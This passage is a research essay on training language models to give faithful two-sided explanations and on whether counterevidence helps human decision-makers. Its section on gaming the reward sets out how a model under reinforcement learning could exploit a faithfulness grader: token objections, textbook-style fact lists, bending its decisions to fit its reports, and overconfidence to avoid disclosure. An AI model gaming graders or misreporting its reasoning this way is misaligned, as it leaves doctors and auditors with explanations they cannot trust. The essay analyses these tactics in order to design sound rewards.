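Unlike the other methods, the formula used by Doi and colleagues gives a word a positive score, I(w), if it supports the answer and a negative one if it counts against it. For the heart patient, before rounding, chest pain would score +45 percentage points, age +10, cholesterol 0 and the ECG −14. Doi and colleagues then kept only the highest value, so the training example would read "chest pain". They had calculated the direction and size of the counterevidence but didn't train the model to report it.

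### A signed reward for the heart patient

A reward could use those discarded values. In one illustrative version, which is not from any of these studies, the model should report every fact that shifts its estimate by more than 10 percentage points and the direction of each shift.

For each such fact, the explanation gains one point for giving the right direction, loses one for giving the wrong direction, and scores zero for leaving the fact out. Smaller influences are optional, and describing them correctly doesn't change the score. The explanation loses a point if it gets their direction wrong or attributes an effect to a fact that had none. The reward is the total divided by the number of facts above the threshold.

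Chest pain and the ECG are above the threshold, and age is just below it, at 9.6 points before rounding. The table compares this reward with the one that Cheah and colleagues would give after inserting the ECG.

| Explanation | Matching mentions to flips | Signed reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, because of the chest pain" | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Yes, because of the chest pain, despite the normal ECG" | 0 | 1 |
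| "Yes, because of the chest pain and the normal ECG" | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes, because of the chest pain, despite the normal ECG and the normal cholesterol" | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Yes, because of the chest pain, the age, the ECG and the cholesterol" | 0 | −0.5 |

The signed reward gives the highest score to the explanation that correctly reports the outweighed evidence. The explanation that presents the ECG as support and the one that invents an objection both score lower.

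It takes more computation. With four facts, each patient's case requires five runs of the model if its probabilities are available. If the researchers have to count answers instead, measuring the ECG's effect to within about 3 percentage points would take roughly 1,000 runs of each version, or 5,000 for this patient. Training can tolerate noisier measurements, but errors near the threshold would sometimes cause it to penalise an honest report. As with the signed test, a grader must also judge which role each explanation gives each fact.

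### How a model could game it

Reinforcement learning finds whatever earns the reward, so a signed reward needs testing against the obvious shortcuts.

Token objections are the mildest problem. An example from Cheah et al. shows what they could look like. Qwen was asked whether a sentence about a cyclist riding down a road implied that he was fixing his bike. It answered "no" on its own, but "maybe" when the prompt included a colleague's opinion that the answer was "maybe". The trained model's explanation argued for "maybe" on the merits and then added that the colleague's answer "is correct". This earned full reward because it contained the word "colleague", although it didn't indicate that the opinion had changed the answer. Turpin et al. used a stricter grader, which gave no credit to responses that only expressed agreement with a cue after reaching a conclusion independently.

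A signed reward would also give no credit here, since the sentence doesn't present the colleague's opinion as a reason. But a model could still learn to tack "despite the normal ECG" onto the end of an otherwise one-sided argument. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained by reinforcement learning. When their chains of thought mentioned a reward hack, they generally did so only in passing. To prevent this, the grader should require the model to state how much the evidence changed its estimate, such as "without the ECG I would have estimated 92%", and deduct marks in proportion to the error. It should also give no credit for vague objections such as "symptoms vary between patients", because they don't refer to a fact that someone could delete from the notes to test whether it mattered.

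Copying the input fails, as the last row of the table shows, but a model could do better by listing every fact with the direction a medical textbook would give it: chest pain and age for the diagnosis, normal ECG and normal cholesterol against. That list scores 0.5 without using any knowledge of how the model decided, and it would score 1 for any patient whose facts all affected the model as a textbook would predict.

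Training therefore needs plenty of cases in which the model's decision differs from what an outsider would guess. For their ordinary questions, Hase and Potts kept only altered versions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer, so that the simulator had to rely on the chain of thought. For medical notes, the equivalent would be to favour patients for whom the model gave a normal result surprisingly little or too much weight.

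The most serious shortcut is for the model to change its decision to fit the report. If the model stopped using the ECG, its estimate for the heart patient would rise to 92%. "Yes, because of the chest pain" would then be a faithful explanation and earn full marks, because there would be no counterevidence left to report, even though the diagnosis would be worse.

Overconfidence would also let the model avoid disclosure. If training added 5 to the log-odds of every diagnosis, the estimate would be 99.8%, and even deleting the chest pain would lower it by only about one percentage point. No fact would pass the 10-point threshold, so the model would not have to disclose anything. Measuring effects in log-odds prevents this, since removing the ECG would still add 1.2, but the model would again have to report trivial objections when the answer is almost certain.

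Hase and Potts gave five times the normal weight to cases in which the chain of thought made the difference between a right and a wrong prediction. In most of these cases, a cue had changed the answer, so training on them encouraged the model both to be swayed by cues and to admit it. They found that a higher weight could make cues more influential, while a weight of five kept their influence roughly constant in large models. To hold decisions steady, they also trained the model on many of its own answers to the questions without cues. Accuracy usually fell by only one or two percentage points.

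Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat training a model's descriptions to match its behaviour and training its behaviour to match its descriptions as parts of one programme, and they expect progress on either to help the other. Changing the behaviour is reasonable when the description states a standard the model ought to meet, such as refusing dangerous requests. In a diagnosis, the description should change instead, because the ECG should keep whatever weight makes the estimate accurate. Pres and colleagues also warn that a model can satisfy a consistency score with unhelpful behaviour, and recommend combining consistency training with ordinary rewards for good answers or with limits on how far the model may change.

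For post-hoc explanations, a simpler safeguard would be to leave the model that makes the diagnosis unchanged and train a separate copy only to write the explanations. The reward could then not affect the diagnosis, and the measured effects of the chest pain and the ECG would remain accurate. A chain of thought cannot be separated from the diagnosis in this way because the reasoning helps to produce the answer. Any training that changes how the model writes about the ECG may therefore also change how much the ECG affects the diagnosis.

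## Does hearing the counterevidence help the person who decides?

Even a model that reports the normal ECG accurately may not help the doctor who reads the report. She can go wrong in two ways. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. When researchers know which answers are right, they can measure both:

over-reliance = P(accept | the answer is wrong)

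under-reliance = P(reject | the answer is right).

Some studies count only the cases in which the person disagreed with the AI at first.

An explanation can make people more likely to accept an answer whether it is right or wrong, which reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. They feel more confident but are no better at telling good answers from bad ones. Counterevidence could have the opposite effect and make them doubt every answer, including the right ones.

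### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested both possibilities. They showed high school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Few participants could solve the problems themselves, so most had to judge each answer by whatever came with it. Each of the five conditions had 25 people.

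| What participants saw with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 39.6% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.0% | 26.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 32.3% | 60.4% |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 51.0% | 34.0% | 56.2% |
| R1's full reasoning | 54.0% | 25.0% | 60.4% |

The one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Adding the case against the answer cut over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) by 11 percentage points but raised under-reliance (rejecting right ones) by 6. Total accuracy hardly changed. People who saw R1's full reasoning were equally accurate but made a different mix of errors.

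Each condition in the study produced only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the 11-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, even assuming the judgments are independent.

The effect may also depend on what the reader already knows. Among participants who said they could not solve a problem, 56.7% of judgments were correct with arguments on both sides and 51.2% with the one-sided argument. Among those who said they knew the answer at once, 61.5% were correct with arguments on both sides and 76.9% with the one-sided argument. These subgroups are smaller still, but objections could plausibly make someone doubt an answer that was right to begin with.

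### Explanations that people like

Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the two-sided one 72% of the time. Such ratings are a poor guide to what helps people judge correctly. When participants in the same study rated R1's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of its answers, but only 56% of their judgments were correct.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found a similar mismatch. They gave 50 people reasoning from GPT-5 in six formats, some of it with a planted error. The most popular format was a plan followed by the steps that carried it out. People reading it wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of correct examples, compared with 7.7% for plain step-by-step reasoning. They found the planted error in 57.1% of cases, compared with 95.5%. Each person judged only one example in each format, so the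 difference in false alarms may come down to a few people.

None of the six formats was a two-sided report, so the study can't show whether counterevidence helps. It does suggest that developers shouldn't choose an explanation's format by asking users which they prefer. Fernandes and colleagues (2026) give another reason. They had 559 people solve ten reasoning problems of the kind used in law school admission tests. Adding a summary of the AI's reasoning to its answer raised people's trust but didn't change their performance.

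In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model, and rated whether the sources it cited supported its answer. They were more likely to accept the model's answer, right or wrong, when they thought at least one source supported it. In those cases, they adopted 77% of the right answers they had missed on their own, compared with 34% otherwise, but resisted only 35% of the wrong answers that contradicted their own correct ones, compared with 92% otherwise. The physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have called a source supportive because the answer had already convinced them.

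### Explaining why the evidence conflicts

The fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* is closer to the heart patient's case, because some of its explanations named evidence that had lowered the model's certainty. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) describe it in full in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 people to consider eight claims that an AI had judged true or false, and half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

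One group read explanations that justified the AI's verdict. Another read explanations of the AI's uncertainty, which showed where the evidence agreed or conflicted. A third saw only the verdict and a percentage for how certain the AI was.

| Explanation | Wrong verdicts used | Right verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 39.5% | 76.1% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 32.1% | 71.4% |
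| None | 35.5% | 72.8% |

As in Palod and colleagues' study, people who read about the conflict used fewer verdicts of both kinds. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and one participant found some of the AI's output "very contradictory and confused".

All participants could also open the two documents behind the AI's verdict, which may have made the explanations less important. Of those given no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those given one. The explanations therefore saved some reading but made people more dependent on what they included. Readers who can't check the evidence themselves would probably benefit most from an accurate two-sided report and be harmed most by a wrong one.

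### Debates, and how often the AI is right

Hearing the counterevidence helps most clearly in experiments on debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser. They assign the adviser one answer to argue for, and that answer is wrong about half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19 in 448 debate sessions and 448 sessions with a single adviser. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. People with mainstream views about COVID-19 switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of single-adviser sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates.

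Debate also improved calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing the single adviser, so with the adviser they did worse than if they had always said 50%. The drawback was time, since a session of either kind took about 11 minutes.

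Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a larger gain from debate on unfamiliar scientific topics. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after advice from a single adviser. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61.3% of answers were correct after the debate. Among answers given with confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were correct.

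These comparisons make debate look better than it is, because a real model usually argues for the answer it thinks is right and is wrong less than half the time. In a more realistic test, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025, *Confirmation bias*) had 192 participants talk to a version of GPT-4 that had answered 75% of the questions correctly. The participants knew that it was right most of the time. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers, which improved their accuracy where the model was wrong but gave no advantage overall.

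Simple arithmetic shows how that can happen. If p is the share of the AI's answers that are right, then

correct decisions = p(1 − under-reliance) + (1 − p)(1 − over-reliance).

With the rates from Palod and colleagues, seeing arguments for both sides leads people to decide correctly more often than seeing a one-sided argument, but only if the AI is right less than about 64% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people would decide correctly in 66% of cases with both sides and 71% with one, well below the 90% they would get by accepting every answer. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because people would probably trust a more accurate AI more.

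The two errors may also differ in how much harm they do. At 90% accuracy and the same rates, two-sided arguments would still be the better choice if accepting a wrong answer did more than about five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true when the AI has ruled out heart disease and doubting a correct answer would lead only to one unnecessary test.

### Extra effort, and when to spend it

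Reading the case against an answer takes time, and people may not bother. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) tested Miller's proposal to show evidence without a recommendation. In the experiment, 375 people estimated how likely it was that various Germans earned more than the median income.

| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
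| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant, but every group with evidence was significantly slower than the groups without it. Only 63% of the people who had to click to see the evidence did so in every round. The AI scored 0.178, not much better than people working alone, so they had little to gain from its help.

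An earlier experiment, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), compared a similar design with recommendations and with explanations alone. Kornowicz reports that participants who saw evidence for each option made better decisions without taking longer. They sorted house prices into low, medium and high using six facts, whereas Kornowicz's participants had 20 facts about each person, so showing all the evidence may work only when there isn't much of it.

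Timing matters too, because people's reliance on an assistant varies with their trust in it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) asked doctors to make diagnoses and laypeople to answer science questions with a simulated AI assistant. After each decision, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant out of 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

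The researchers then added one or two reasons the assistant might be wrong. Showing these reasons only when people's trust was high reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. The benefit shrank when the reasons appeared every time. In the setting where the assistant was overconfident, people with high trust did worse than if they had seen none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop examining the reasons when they are always there.

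This weakens the case for a rule that a model must always report counterevidence, and it supports a threshold that excludes minor objections. Adjusting the report to the reader's trust would be harder, because the researchers could not reliably infer trust from people's behaviour and had to keep asking them about it. Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down, since a ten-second pause with no added text also reduced over-reliance when trust was high.

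### Must the evidence have moved the model?

In most of the experiments where counterevidence helped, it had not affected the AI's answer. Palod and colleagues had a different model, DeepSeek V3, write the arguments about R1's answers. Researchers assigned the debaters their sides. A random draw decided whether Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant would be right, so it had no reasons for its answers, and GPT-4o wrote the objections.

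Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, came closest to a direct comparison. They asked 178 people to pick out fake hotel reviews with a model's help. Each person saw 20 reviews, and the model was wrong about 8 of them. One group saw both the words that had pushed the model towards "real" and those that had pushed it towards "deceptive". Another group saw the words supporting the model's prediction, then a second model's opposite prediction and the words supporting that. Over-reliance was significantly lower in the second group (p = 0.009), although the second model's reasons had played no part in the first model's decision. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

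The comparison is confounded because the second group also learned that another model disagreed, which is itself a reason for doubt. Still, Kornowicz's null result suggests the same conclusion. The evidence in that study came from the AI's own formula, so it described what had affected the AI's output, yet it didn't improve decisions. Even an accidental warning can help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies.

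No experiment has compared how people respond to the same true objection when it affected the model and when it didn't. But the existing results suggest that someone who only has to accept or reject an answer needs objections that are true and relevant, whether they come from the model or from another source, such as a cardiology textbook.

Faithfulness matters more to a doctor who uses the model's estimate as a starting point. Suppose a model reports "Heart disease is very likely (92%), despite the normal ECG". If the estimate already accounts for the ECG, and she agrees with the weight it was given, she should leave the estimate at 92%. If the model ignored the ECG and added the phrase because such phrases sound careful, she should subtract 1.2 from the log-odds, which gives 79%. The phrase is equally true and relevant in both cases. If she wrongly believes that the estimate accounts for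 the ECG, she will put the chance that the patient doesn't have heart disease at 8% when it should be 21%.

An auditor, such as a hospital official deciding whether to approve the model, uses counterevidence differently, to learn how the model decides, so a bad reason can be the most useful thing in a report. In an example from Warren and colleagues, an AI judged it false that a windmill could never generate as much energy as people had spent on building it, but with only 31% certainty. According to the explanation, the words "never generate" in one document had lowered its certainty because they matched the claim. But they came from a headline denying that a professor had said any such thing. This counterevidence is useless to someone checking the claim. If the explanation is accurate, though, it shows an auditor that matching words can sway the model even in a sentence that rejects them.

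Reporting a true objection that never affected the model's answer misleads an auditor. "Despite the normal ECG" would suggest that the model takes ECGs into account, and the hospital might approve it on that basis. But a model that ignored ECGs would still answer yes for the patient with no chest pain, whose normal ECG should lower the estimate from 62% to 33%.
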